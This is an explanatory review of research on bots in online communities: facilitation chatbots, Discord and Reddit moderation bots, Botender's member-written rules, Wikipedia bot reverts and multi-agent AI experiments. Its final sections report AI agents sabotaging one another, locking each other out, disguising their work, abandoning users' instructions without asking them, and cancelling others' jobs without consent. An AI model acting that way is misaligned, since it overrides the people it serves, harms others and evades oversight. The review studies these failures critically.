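In the interviews, members said they were relieved that they did not have to call on one another. One said that when a person asks a silent member to speak, "it seems like you are attacking that person", but that nobody could blame the bot because it was "totally objective". The bot did apply the same rule to everyone, but its developers chose to count words, which favours someone who makes a point at length over someone who makes it briefly.

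### Prompting people in public or in private

GroupfeedBot asked quiet members questions in front of everyone. Do, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, tested whether asking privately would be better. They recruited 185 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and divided them into 42 groups of three to six. Each group had 30 minutes to write a slogan for a bake sale. Every six minutes, a scripted program called FacilitatorBot looked for the member who had sent the fewest messages or used the fewest different words.

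In some groups, the chatbot then named that member and asked for their opinion, either publicly or in a message only they could see. In others, it addressed everyone, again publicly or privately, and mentioned that some people had written less. Control groups got only a general statement that balanced participation is important. Each condition had seven groups.

The researchers measured imbalance with the Gini coefficient, giving more weight to better messages. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how embarrassing and intrusive the bot's messages were.

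| FacilitatorBot's message | Imbalance | Embarrassment | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, naming one member | 0.19 | 3.91 | 3.75 |
| Private, naming one member | 0.11 | 3.38 | 2.89 |
| Public, to everyone | 0.10 | 3.58 | 4.06 |
| Private, to everyone | 0.13 | 3.23 | 3.76 |
| General statement only | 0.15 | 4.12 | 4.34 |

Participation was significantly more even when the bot named someone privately than when it did so publicly. In a group of four that sent 80 equally good messages, an imbalance of 0.11 would mean a split such as 25, 22, 18 and 15, while 0.19 would mean one such as 30, 23, 15 and 12.

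Do and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people usually respond more to pressure when others are watching. Some participants did feel obliged to answer a public message. But 20 people in that condition said the message could embarrass someone or make them withdraw, and ten said the person could feel singled out or even attacked. The researchers suggest that a public prompt may get a shy person to reply once but then say less.

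That explanation fits the comments, but the result comes from seven groups that varied a great deal. The published average and spread would look the same if six groups had an imbalance of 0.15, the control average, and one extremely lopsided group had 0.43. The experiment therefore gives some reason to avoid public prompts, but it can't show that they usually backfire. The general statement also named nobody yet got the worst ratings for embarrassment and intrusiveness, so being singled out cannot be the only thing that made people uncomfortable.

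Private prompts had drawbacks too. Twelve people in the groups where the bot named someone privately thought its messages were easy to ignore. Eight complained about a lack of transparency, and nine said the recipient might still feel singled out.

In a sixth condition, the bot privately asked the most active member to bring the quietest one into the conversation. People found this less embarrassing and less intrusive than a public prompt from the bot, with ratings of 2.93 and 2.86. Many of the active members wrote something more natural than the bot's suggested text, such as asking which slogan the other person liked best, but others ignored the request. The private request did not make participation significantly more even than a public prompt did.

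No form of prompting produced significantly better slogans. Do and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too short and easy for wider participation to help. A group that mainly wants better decisions would need other evidence before installing such a bot, though fairness may be a good enough reason to install one.

### When the bot misjudges someone

A bot that counts messages will sometimes criticise a person who is contributing well, such as someone who has spent five minutes thinking about the problem. In *To Err is AI* (2023), Do, Kong and colleagues deliberately made FacilitatorBot's judgements wrong. They had 175 people, in groups of three to six, write a short advertisement for a bake sale. Each group also contained an automated member, disguised as a person, that sent only two short messages.

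In some groups, the bot privately told every member that they were contributing too little. In others, it told everyone that they were doing their share, and so failed to detect the automated member. In half the groups of each kind, members could correct the bot by rating their own contribution, and it apologised if they disagreed with its assessment. A separate control group received a general message about the value of different opinions.

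False criticism made people work harder and like the bot less. Without corrections, the quality-weighted number of messages averaged 110 in groups the bot criticised and 80 in groups it reassured. Willingness to use the bot was 2.69 out of 7 after criticism, 4.96 after reassurance and 4.01 in the control group. People who were criticised also rated their experience with the other members lower (6.16 compared with 6.77), although the other members had done nothing to cause this.

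The apology slightly raised the rating of the group experience after false criticism, from 6.16 to 6.39, but people were still unwilling to use the bot. One person said the bot had been wrong to make the accusation in the first place. Correcting false reassurance seemed to make people like the bot less, perhaps because they had enjoyed the compliment.

Do and colleagues describe their experiment as a comparison between two kinds of error, but it also compared criticism with praise, and it can't separate the two effects. People might have disliked accurate criticism nearly as much, and they might have welcomed accurate praise. The results therefore don't show that people don't mind when a bot overlooks a problem.

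The reassurance had a drawback that the ratings don't show. Because the bot had mistakenly sent the same message twice, one participant assumed that everyone was contributing, when the automated member had done almost nothing. In a real project, the people doing the extra work might be grateful for the kind words and never find out that someone else was leaving the work to them.

The researchers suggest accepting more false criticism when most of a group is making no progress, because it increases activity. This is doubtful advice for a group that will work together again, because false criticism might increase activity in the short term but would upset members for little clear benefit. Total participation rose, but neither its distribution nor the quality of the finished advertisements improved significantly.

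### Explaining the bot or letting people adjust it

Designers can at least tell people how a bot works if it is going to make mistakes. *Inform, Explain, or Control* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 163 crowdworkers on another advertisement-writing task, with ten groups for each version of the bot. Twice during the discussion, FacilitatorBot told the member with the lowest score that they had been quieter than the others, and told everyone else that they had contributed as much as other people. Because it always picked one person, it would have criticised somebody even in a group whose members had contributed almost equally.

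The baseline version of the bot gave only its assessment. Another version added that its method was 77 per cent accurate. A third explained the scoring and showed people their own message and word counts beside the average for the others. A fourth invited each person to make the bot more or less sensitive to their own silence.

People rated their understanding of the bot highest with the explanation, at 5.68 out of 7, compared with 4.33 to 4.55 for the other versions. They could compare their numbers with everyone else's, and some said the exact counts made sense to them. But members whom the bot had criticised were still embarrassed.

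The accuracy figure seems to have given people a reason to dismiss the message. Quality-weighted contributions averaged 36 in groups shown the figure, significantly less than the 52 in groups with the explanation. One participant pointed out that anyone who disagreed with the bot could dismiss its assessment as an error. Telling people how often a bot is wrong is honest, but it doesn't help them judge whether its assessment of them is correct.

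The sensitivity setting caused the most resentment. People in groups with this setting rated their group experience at 5.52, compared with 6.54 in the baseline, and the difference came mainly from members whom the bot had not criticised. One of them worried that a quiet member could lower the sensitivity and be let "off the hook". Members did ask for lower sensitivity more often after the bot had criticised them (six of 16 cases) than after it had not (seven of 74). The setting had no effect, so active members were objecting to what they thought others could do with it.

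None of the three additions made people significantly more willing to use the bot. Part of the reason was that the bot messaged members privately, so they could judge how it treated them but not how it treated others. The baseline groups also wrote the best advertisements, averaging 3.95 out of 5, compared with 2.80 for groups with the sensitivity setting and 2.92 for those with the accuracy figure. The extra messages may have distracted people from writing.

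### From paid strangers to real groups

Nearly everyone in these facilitation experiments was a stranger to the others in their group. Most were crowdworkers who spent less than an hour on the study, and the researchers split the payment equally so that nobody had to talk to earn it. Participants had little reason to care what the others would think of them afterward. Public criticism could hurt more in a workplace, where a manager might read it, or among people who meet every day, but it could hurt less among friends who know that one of them is always quiet. The experiments can't show which is more likely, because none lasted long enough for members to form relationships with one another or with the bot.

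BabyBot's community had those relationships, but it was one small group with a playful bot. The members' affection for the bot is weak evidence that they would have accepted it as a moderator. None of the studies tested a large server where hundreds of people might read a message about one member.

All the bots also used techniques that predate current language models. BabyBot combined fixed rules with a Markov chain, GroupfeedBot used rules and a standard summarising algorithm, and FacilitatorBot filled in prepared messages. A language model could assess what people contributed instead of counting their words, so it might leave alone a member who had solved the main problem in one sentence.

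But people can check a word count much more easily than a model's opinion that their comments lacked substance. The explanation in the third FacilitatorBot experiment seems to have helped because it contained exact numbers. Language models also still have trouble keeping track of several people's positions, as Yang and colleagues found when they had models arrange meetings.

### Authority and taking sides

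In the 2022 experiment, FacilitatorBot had no formal authority over anyone and could only send messages. The researchers had also told participants that their pay did not depend on how much they said. People still reported pressure to respond when the bot named them publicly. It is reasonable to infer that a bot exercises power over a member when it prompts them in public. It judges their behaviour in front of their peers and makes staying silent look like a refusal, and they can't put the bot in the same position.

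The bot could also give this power to a member. When it asked the most active member to bring in the quietest one, some people enjoyed the responsibility. One felt awkward because the bot seemed to be asking them to lead, which they did not usually see themselves doing. The members had not chosen a leader, and the bot picked one by counting messages. A group with an elected chair might reasonably object if its bot did this.

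When a chatbot messages one member privately, that member doesn't have to receive help in front of the group, but the others can't see that they are getting it. Participants noticed this even when the chatbot only encouraged someone to speak. The secrecy would probably matter more with an AI agent that can do part of a member's work. Suppose two members of a club disagree about whether to buy new equipment, and the club's agent privately helps one of them write a persuasive case. The other may think they are arguing with a fellow member on equal terms. The private help would be much less objectionable if both knew that the agent would help either of them.

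Groups also seem to judge a bot partly by whose side it appears to take. No experiment tested this directly, but several results are consistent with it. GroupfeedBot's users accepted its criticism because they thought it was neutral. Active members disliked the sensitivity setting because they thought it favoured people who were doing less. People also doubted whether Liv, the personal agent in a group chat, was speaking for its owner. Alternatively, people may simply like bots that make their own lives easier. In that case, someone who rarely speaks might have liked the sensitivity setting, which would be consistent with the lower ratings coming mainly from people the bot had not criticised.

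A group could prevent some of these disputes by deciding, before the bot sends its first message, whether it may name people in public, what it should count as a contribution, and whether a person can ask it to stop prompting them. Members would also need to decide who can see its private messages. In the 2022 experiment, participants in the private conditions saw all of these messages after the discussion, which let them check how the bot had treated everyone. People who will meet again might prefer a record of how many private messages the bot sent and what kind of help it gave, without the recipients' names.

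## Can a community write its own bot's rules?

BabyBot's community chose the bot's new name, but only the researchers could change its program. Many groups have similarly limited control because they use third-party bots, whose developers usually know nothing about the group. A group can adjust the settings a developer provides, rely on a member who can program, or ask a stranger to write a bot. With language models, members can now also write a bot's instructions themselves in ordinary sentences.

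### Bots from outside developers

Hwang, Kiene and colleagues interviewed 16 current or former leaders of Discord servers for *Adopting Third-party Bots for Managing Online Communities* (2024). Adding a bot meant giving it administrator permissions, including the power to remove and ban people, so leaders had to trust a developer they might never have met. Few had encountered a malicious developer. But some developers had accidentally leaked the tokens that control their bots, and strangers had used them to wreck servers. Another developer lost a bot's data, which erased one leader's moderation settings for a server.

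Finding a suitable bot also took work, because many bots did nearly the same thing and their differences became clear only in use. One leader preferred a moderation bot because it accepted a whole list of banned words at once, while another bot required entering them one at a time. Another leader expected to set up a bot in an hour and needed a week. Leaders often combined several bots into what one called a "bot stack", using the functions they liked from each, but they were limited to functions that somebody had already built.

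Leaders got a lot of help. Many developers ran support servers where experienced users answered questions, sometimes within seconds, and people with no programming background learned to configure complicated bots. Some leaders tried out bots with a few trusted members in a private copy of their server. Ordinary members also suggested bots and noticed problems moderators had missed. The leaders still made the final decision, and one expected members who wanted a bot to "fight a bit" for it. Because Hwang and colleagues interviewed only leaders who had adopted bots, their study can't show how many groups gave up or what ordinary members thought of the result.

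Running a custom bot gives a group more control but also more work, because the group takes on what one leader called "ownership over the problems."

### Asking a stranger to write a bot

Reddit has forums where people with an idea for a bot can look for a programmer. *Could You Define That in Bot Terms?* (Long, Vines and colleagues, 2017) analysed 2,284 posts and 14,822 comments from three of them, from 2012 to 2016. Of the posts, 1,344 came from the main request forum, r/requestabot, 150 from an older request forum and 790 from a forum for general discussion of bots. The researchers excluded 806 posts that were repeats, concerned other platforms or did not mention a particular bot. Nearly half of the rest were about administrative work, such as scheduling posts.

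People often asked for things that simple bots could not do. One person wanted a bot modelled on television's Judge Judy to shout "SILENCE!" at obnoxious users, and a programmer asked for a definition of obnoxious "in quantitative terms". Programmers could be just as hard to understand. Some replied with code that the requester did not know how to run. Many would write a bot for free but would not pay to keep it online, so some finished bots never went into use.

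FallacyBot did what its author intended and still annoyed people. It was the first bot that a programmer built on request, and its supporters presented it as a model for others. It looked for terms such as "ad hominem" and "red herring" and replied with an explanation of the fallacy. When people in one forum discussed whether something was a loaded question, it posted the definition about ten times. Its developer limited it to two posts per discussion and then to replying only when someone called it, but eventually the bot stopped running.

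A language model could handle a request about obnoxious users without a numerical definition of "obnoxious". But the people writing its instructions could still fail to anticipate a conversation like the one FallacyBot spoiled.

### Who writes and sees AutoModerator's rules?

The best-known shared bot on Reddit is AutoModerator, which acts on posts and comments that match patterns chosen by a community's moderators. Chad Birch, a Reddit moderator, wrote it, and Reddit later made it an official feature. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), a study of 126 Reddit communities, found that bots of all kinds carried out 73 per cent of moderation actions, or 18,843 of 25,812 a day. Removing posts and comments made up 38 per cent of the bots' work.

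For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied AutoModerator by working as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 other moderators. AutoModerator's rules use regular expressions, a compact notation for describing patterns of text. Hwang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that moderators without technical experience found the tool harder to use and might not foresee which innocent posts a rule would catch. They also cite it among research showing that a small group of skilled users tends to do the work of adopting these tools.

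Moderators often discover mistakes only after a bot's rule has removed someone's post. *ModSandbox* (2022) proposes helping them predict these mistakes before they turn the rule on. That would help whoever writes the rules, but ordinary members would still have no part in writing them.

Moderators also have a reason not to show members the rules, because spammers who can read a filter can write around it. Hwang and colleagues recommend limiting who takes part in setting up such bots, and for how long. But when the rules are hidden, someone whose post disappears can't tell whether they broke a sensible rule or used an innocent word that matched a pattern. Moderators could reduce this problem by publishing the purpose of each rule while keeping the exact patterns private.

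Reddit is now moving away from pattern matching. The Next Web (2026) reports that Reddit's new Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post matches the intent of a community's rule, and will eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement tools. According to Social Media Today, moderators can preview a rule, read logs of its actions, and choose whether it removes posts or sends them to a person for review. Reddit has tested Rules Hub in about 700 communities. More moderators will be able to write rules when they don't need regular expressions, but the decisions still belong to moderators rather than to the members as a whole.

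### Fixed settings and concrete cases

Koala, a chatbot that joined group brainstorming sessions in Slack, let participants change four settings by clicking buttons, without writing anything. One setting controlled how readily it spoke. This was useful because, according to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, participants felt overwhelmed by Koala's unprompted contributions, even though they preferred working with it.

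Settings like these are quick to use and hard to get badly wrong, but they cover only what the designers thought of. If each of the four settings had three levels, a group could choose among 81 versions of the bot, but none would take account of the group's jokes or the subjects that upset its members.

*PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a system that lets people write rules in their own words, though the rules are for people, not for a bot. Members discuss and vote on whether a particular action should be allowed, whatever the current policy says. They then use these cases to criticise and revise the policy. Every student in a class might support a ban on using AI for essays, for example, but half of them might think it acceptable to have a chatbot correct their grammar. Voting on that case would reveal the disagreement before a student got into trouble.

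### How Botender works

Members of a PolicyCraft group write the cases themselves. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a community's bot, but has a language model produce most of the cases. The system is built for Discord and uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

A Botender bot has a list of tasks, each with a trigger that describes when to act and an action that describes what to do. When someone posts a message, the model checks whether it fits any trigger and, if so, writes a reply. The model receives only that message and the channel's name, not the earlier conversation. Discord displays the task's name beside the reply, so a member who dislikes the reply knows which task to change.

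To change the bot, a member writes a proposal, ideally with a first draft of the trigger and action. The system opens a Discord thread to discuss it and generates test cases, each with an imaginary message and the bot's reply. It checks the draft for ambiguous words, wording that is too narrow, and instructions that might harm the community, for example by discouraging people from taking part. A model writes messages meant to expose these problems. The system then runs the bot on each message, checks whether the reply illustrates the problem, and selects five cases to show members.

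Members give each of the bot's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The system saves any case they vote on, and a split vote gives them something specific to discuss. Anyone with access can then edit the bot's instructions. Before saving an edit, they must rerun the saved cases, look at some new ones and vote on at least one case. Programmers call rerunning old cases regression testing, and use it to check that fixing one fault hasn't brought back another.

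A proposal needs three votes in favour before anyone can deploy it to the live bot, though a community can change that number. Each voter must judge at least one saved case before voting. The system then announces the change on Discord.

### What does "welcome newcomers warmly" mean?

Suppose five members of a gaming server write a task with the trigger "when a newcomer posts" and the action "welcome newcomers warmly". All five like the wording, but two test cases could show that they meant different things by it.

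In the first, someone writes in the introductions channel that they have just joined and will mostly read. The bot replies with a cheerful paragraph and asks about their favourite game, where they live and when they usually play. Three members think this is friendly, but the other two think it pressures someone who has just said they will mostly read.

In the second, a new member writes in the help channel that a crash has deleted two weeks of their progress. The bot sends a row of party emojis and says how happy everyone is to see them. This time four members vote against the reply. They think a warm reply would be one that helps the person recover the file. The fifth thinks every newcomer should get the same greeting and a volunteer can deal with the crash.

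Describing what the bot should do would be easier for the members than continuing to argue about the word "warmly". One of them adds, "Ask what they need help with." The reply in the help channel improves. But when the system repeats the first case, the bot asks the quiet newcomer what they need, which the two objectors like no better than the original questions.

A better version might tell the bot to greet people in the introductions channel with one sentence and no questions, and, in the help channel, to link to the recovery guide. The bot will still sometimes miss newcomers because it has no access to join dates and has to infer from the message who is new. Members also still have to choose between a lively greeting and a brief one, since the test cases only make that choice clear.

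### Testing Botender

To test whether the generated cases were useful, Kuo and colleagues recruited 90 people with experience of online groups. Each person read one of nine bot instructions and compared five cases from Botender with five ordinary test cases, without knowing where either set came from. Most people thought Botender's set revealed more problems. On average, they rated its cases higher for revealing ways to improve the instructions (4.1 compared with 3.5) and for showing replies that people might disagree about (3.9 compared with 3.2).

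These differences are fairly small, and the ordinary cases were not designed to expose faults. The participants also judged bots for communities they didn't belong to, so their second rating measures how much disagreement they could imagine, which may differ from how much a real group would have.

The researchers then ran a five-day trial with 31 people in six Discord servers.

| Server | Participants | Members | Proposals | Tasks deployed |
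|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 5 | 5 | 32 | 18 |
| Fans of an indie band | 3 | 17 | 3 | 4 |
| Research lab | 6 | 27 | 23 | 10 |
| Gaming group | 6 | 50 | 37 | 17 |
| Friends who socialise and play games | 5 | 66 | 28 | 16 |
| Student hackathon organisers | 6 | 429 | 14 | 4 |

Participants made bots that an outside developer probably would not have offered them. The band's bot greeted fans in a flamboyant but mournful way, because the band plays sad country songs. Another group's bot answered angry messages in the voice of an old cowboy calming a horse. Participants rated the bots an average of 6.10 out of 7 for how well they reflected their community's needs and culture, and 30 of the 31 wanted to keep using Botender.

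Participants rated the test cases at 6.31 for revealing ways to improve the bot and 5.45 for showing where people might disagree. The three people in the band's server found little to disagree about. Participants said that 59 per cent of their edits responded to particular cases and 37 per cent to more general issues. Botender had generated 95 per cent of the 800 cases they saved.

Those last figures partly reflect how the software worked. It showed people generated cases, required them to vote on at least one before saving an edit, and saved the ones they voted on. No group used a version without the cases, so the trial doesn't measure how much the cases improved the finished bots. It does show that people who can't program can produce a working bot they like.

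### Who would take part?

About 5 per cent of the six servers' 594 members took part. Each participant was paid $100 and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, and each group had to deploy at least three tasks, so the study is weak evidence that members would do the same work without pay once the novelty had worn off. By default, only administrators can see the Discord channel where members discuss the bot, although they can let others in.

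Kuo and colleagues tried to make participation easy by using plain language and keeping discussions on Discord. Participants liked both features, and one with no coding background found Botender much easier than other bots. For larger servers, the researchers suggest that people who know the community well could edit proposals while others contribute test cases. A participant suggested letting members rate the live bot's messages with Discord reactions. The researchers did not test either idea.

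Hwang and colleagues' interviews are somewhat encouraging, because ordinary members suggested bots and helped test them without being paid by researchers. Reacting to a bad reply would take even less effort. It seems realistic to expect many members to help a little, but not to expect most of them to draft instructions.

When few people take part, the default of three votes gives a small group a lot of power. In the server with 429 members, three people are 0.7 per cent of the membership, so an idea that appeals to one person in a hundred has enough supporters to pass. But requiring a majority would mean collecting 215 votes to change a greeting. A better rule for minor tasks might be to keep the low threshold, but wait a few days before adopting a proposal and hold it back if anyone raises a serious objection.

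### When members want a harmful bot

More participation would not always protect a minority. Long and colleagues found two requests for a bot that would check whether a woman had posted nude pictures of herself elsewhere on Reddit. Some commenters objected, but many more approved, and somebody built it. A vote among those commenters would also have approved the bot, and the women whose histories it searched would have had no more say than anyone else.

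Botender's test cases are meant to make members think about such effects before they vote. In the trial, one group became reluctant to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing it dismiss people's feelings. Another was worried about a task that referred to religion, but agreed to it once the test cases showed that the replies were appropriate. These are only two anecdotes from small groups whose members probably cared about one another's reactions. A group that wants to humiliate someone could be pleased by the same cases.

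Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that Botender can do little about power differences within a community. The only participant who didn't want to keep using it was an administrator who thought they should be able to remove a task without other people's votes. The researchers reply that a server can set the vote threshold to one and let a single administrator do all the editing, though they prefer a more democratic arrangement.

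The administrator had a good point about removal. A new task affects everyone, so it should have some support, but a group should not have to collect three votes to switch off a task that is hurting someone. The group could also require consent from anyone a task singles out.

### Will the bot follow its instructions?

Even if everyone agrees on the wording, a language model may not do what they expect. Botender partly addresses this by making people judge the bot's replies as well as its instructions. If a phrase leads to an unintended reply in a test case, members can change the phrase before the bot goes live.

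Passing a test once is not very reassuring, though, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. If a bot replies badly to a particular message in one run out of five, it will still pass a single test 80 per cent of the time. Ten independent runs would have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of exposing the fault. A group should therefore repeat the tests for any reply that could do real harm, and rerun all its saved cases if it switches models.

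Some participants expected the bot to learn from their votes and were surprised when it didn't. Kuo and colleagues suggest that a future version could use the votes to recommend new wording, which members could accept or reject. They argue against letting the bot rewrite its own instructions without showing members the changes, because communities often want to keep control of the systems they rely on.

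Another solution is to use the model only to write the rule. vibe-mod's *A field guide to deterministic moderation* describes a Reddit tool in which a model turns a plain sentence into a fixed rule, which ordinary software then applies. The developers are promoting their own product, but the approach makes sense for a rule such as "hold posts from accounts less than a week old". It would work less well for recognising an insult or greeting a newcomer, where a fixed rule could fail as FallacyBot did. If moderators need a model's judgement in those cases, they can at least have it send suspected violations to a person before anything is removed, an option Rules Hub also offers.

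A bot's tasks may conflict even if the instructions for each are clear. For example, if a bot has separate tasks for welcoming members, warning them about their language and impersonating a cowboy, a member who swears in the help channel about losing their progress could trigger all three. Botender's algorithm doesn't check for such conflicts, and participants in the trial asked for test cases that would reveal them.

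## Do approved bots work against one another?

Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group reviews one task at a time, so it can approve two bots that each work well alone but undo each other's edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) concluded that this happened often and reported that the "fights" could continue for years. PLOS ONE published the paper in February 2017, and it received a lot of news coverage, much of which portrayed the bots as out of control.

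### How the researchers counted fights

Tsvetkova and colleagues identified 1,549 bots in the edit histories of 13 Wikipedia language editions from 2001 to 2010. They used software to compare each version of an article with earlier ones. An exact match meant that someone had undone every change in between, and the researchers recorded this as a revert of whoever had made the first of those changes.

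On English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over a decade, while a person reverted other people about three times. Tsvetkova and colleagues pointed out that bots edit far more than people do, so the higher count does not mean that bots are more prone to revert each other. Reverts of other bots made up about 0.2 per cent of bots' edits, compared with about 8 per cent for reverts between people.

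The researchers found evidence of long fights by following pairs of bots over time. They kept a running score for each pair, which went up by one when bot A reverted bot B and down by one when B reverted A. A steady climb meant that only one bot was reverting the other, while a jagged line meant that both were. On English Wikipedia, 46 per cent of the bot pairs with any reverts had reverted in both directions, compared with 9 per cent of the pairs of people. Bots typically took about a month between reverts.

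The running score combined each pair of bots' interactions across all articles, so two bots could appear to have fought for years even if they had never reverted each other twice on the same article.

Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the disagreements probably arose because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the disagreements involved bots that maintained links between language editions. The researchers believed this conflict had already ended, because Wikidata had taken over those links in 2013.

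### What the bots were actually doing

Geiger and Halfaker doubted that most reverts between bots were conflicts. They collected every revert of one bot by another in seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016, and found 561,936 in articles. Half of these undid an edit that was at least 62 days old. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot back on that article.

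The researchers investigated individual cases to find out what the bots had been doing, then sorted the rest by edit summary, using more than 60 text patterns that matched the notes bots leave for particular jobs. They checked random samples against the actual changes, taking 1 per cent of the reverts in each category with more than 10,000 reverts and 100 from each smaller category.

Repairing redirects and updating links between language editions accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts. Only 3.5 per cent were known conflicts, had the word "revert" in the summary, or fitted no category. Geiger and Halfaker therefore concluded that at most 4 per cent were conflicts. For a stricter estimate, they kept only the reverts in this group that came within 180 days of the edit and involved two bots that had clashed more than once on the same page. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5 per cent.

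The true share of conflicts could be higher than either figure. An edit summary describes the job a developer programmed the bot to do, so a faulty bot's summary can describe a routine task even when the edit was wrong. The stricter estimate also leaves out cases in which one bot undoes another's work and the other never restores it. Both researchers had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, and Halfaker still did, but they published their code, data and samples for others to check. Even if the true share were ten times the stricter estimate, about 95 per cent of the reverts would not be conflicts.

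### A revert with no conflict

One supposed fight was over the article about relations between Japan and the United States. In July 2008 an editor replaced the hyphen in its title with a longer dash, as Wikipedia's style manual then recommended. The hyphenated title became a redirect to the article.

In February 2009 another editor added spaces around the dash. The hyphenated page now redirected to the unspaced title, which redirected to the spaced one. Less than five hours later, a bot called Xqbot fixed this by pointing the hyphenated page directly at the spaced title. Later that year a third editor removed the spaces, and a bot called DarknessBot pointed the hyphenated page back at the unspaced title.

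DarknessBot's repair left the page exactly as it had been before Xqbot's edit, so a program comparing versions would record a revert. But each bot had correctly updated the page after a person renamed the article, and both used the same code. If Xqbot had made both repairs, the page would have ended up the same, but Tsvetkova and colleagues would not have counted a revert because they excluded cases in which an account undid its own work.

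The same thing happens on pages that bots use as queues. Geiger and Halfaker found 54,946 bot-on-bot reverts on the page where English Wikipedia's editors report vandals. Bots such as ClueBot NG add reports, and other bots remove them after an administrator has dealt with them.

The original authors do not seem to have answered this criticism directly. In a later paper, *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) describe reverts between Wikipedia's bots as accidental encounters and praise how the site governs bots, which is close to Geiger and Halfaker's view. But Yasseri (2024), in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, still writes that bots can contribute to persistent conflicts with other machines.

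Geiger and Halfaker explain most of the reverts more convincingly than the original paper does. But the paper's more general point, that useful programs can interact badly, is still correct, because this happened in a few cases.

### The real conflicts

In July 2016, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. CyberBot II had approval to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead, even though it labeled these edits as rescuing a source. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, put the missing part back, and CyberBot II deleted it again.

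The bots made 41 of these reverts in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, or about five a day each. A person who reverted that often would have passed the limit of three in 24 hours that 3RRBot was built to check. Several editors complained to CyberBot II's developer, who switched it off, fixed the bug, restarted it and posted a short explanation.

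Mathbot and FrescoBot also reverted each other 41 times, but over two and a half years, from April 2010 to October 2012. Mathbot updated lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics every day. In the code for each link, it wrote the article's title twice, as the destination and as the text to display. Every month or two, FrescoBot removed the duplicate, and Mathbot restored it at its next update. Readers saw the same link either way, which may be why this went on for so long. The bot's developer fixed the problem after someone raised it on a talk page.

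RussBot and Cydebot reversed each other's edits in August 2009 because they took instructions from different places. Editors had decided that the category "Super NES games" should use the console's full name, and an administrator told Cydebot to move the articles. The administrator forgot to update the page for the new category, which still redirected to the old one. RussBot followed that redirect and moved the articles back, and Cydebot then moved them again. RussBot's developer, who was watching the bot closely, removed the redirect and suggested to Cydebot's developer how to prevent a repeat.

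Unlike these three cases, the dispute over Mathbot's index involved a real disagreement about what should happen. Mathbot's lists included links to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which help readers choose between articles with similar names. Members of the mathematics WikiProject used the lists to organise their work, but Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links. Other editors' bots kept replacing the links, and Mathbot kept restoring them.

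Mathbot's developer asked the other developers to make an exception for the lists. They replied that lists meant for the WikiProject belonged on its own pages, outside the encyclopedia proper. The argument involved dozens of participants and an informal poll, lasted two months, and ran to 17,500 words. They eventually agreed that the lists in the encyclopedia would follow the guidelines and that Mathbot would maintain separate ones for the WikiProject.

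A trial before approval would probably not have prevented most of these conflicts. Mathbot could have run perfectly for weeks before FrescoBot's next visit, and CyberBot II's bug caused damage long after AnomieBOT had started running. Editors had already noticed and settled every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, but few people check bot edits, so others may have gone unnoticed.

To limit the fastest loops, two bots that have each reverted the other on an article could both leave it alone and alert their operators. This rule would produce few alerts on English Wikipedia, where only about 1.5 per cent of bot-on-bot reverts in articles belonged to longer exchanges. It would have stopped CyberBot II and AnomieBOT after about 30 reverts instead of 396. It would have done less to limit the conflict between RussBot and Cydebot, which was short but spread across many articles.

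### AI agents with incompatible instructions

RussBot could do little more than move articles from one category to another. An AI agent in the same position has many more ways to produce the result it was assigned. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed.

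Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. With every model, the agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They shut down one another's programs, removed one another's access to the computer and disguised their own work. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, though in some of these an agent had first locked the others out. In most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end.

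In many of the successful truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to step in. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, they settled the matter themselves by testing which version of the program ran best. The agents whose versions lost then abandoned their original instructions. The sabotage stopped, but if three real users had given those instructions, two would not have gotten what they asked for, and no one would have consulted them.

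### One agent for everyone or one for each person

People can also want different things without giving directly contradictory orders. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested groups whose members all needed the same limited resource. It compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one for each person, that could exchange messages. The study used five models and 77 scenarios, and normally ran each scenario 20 times with each arrangement.

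In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers needed their fixes tested and added to a project before a deadline. A third involved a fully booked clinic, which had to fit in urgent patients and find new times for the people they displaced. These are the average results for two Claude models:

| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
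|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue: share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the remaining scenarios, people shared a food order or a booking, and one of them asked for something particular, such as only a side dish. A single agent honoured that request about twice as often as a team did.

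The teams failed for different reasons. When they shared a computing budget, many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents using GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent can therefore raise the group's total score by cancelling someone else's work. A club that judged its agents only by that total would miss the interference, and the person whose job was cancelled would have good reason to object.

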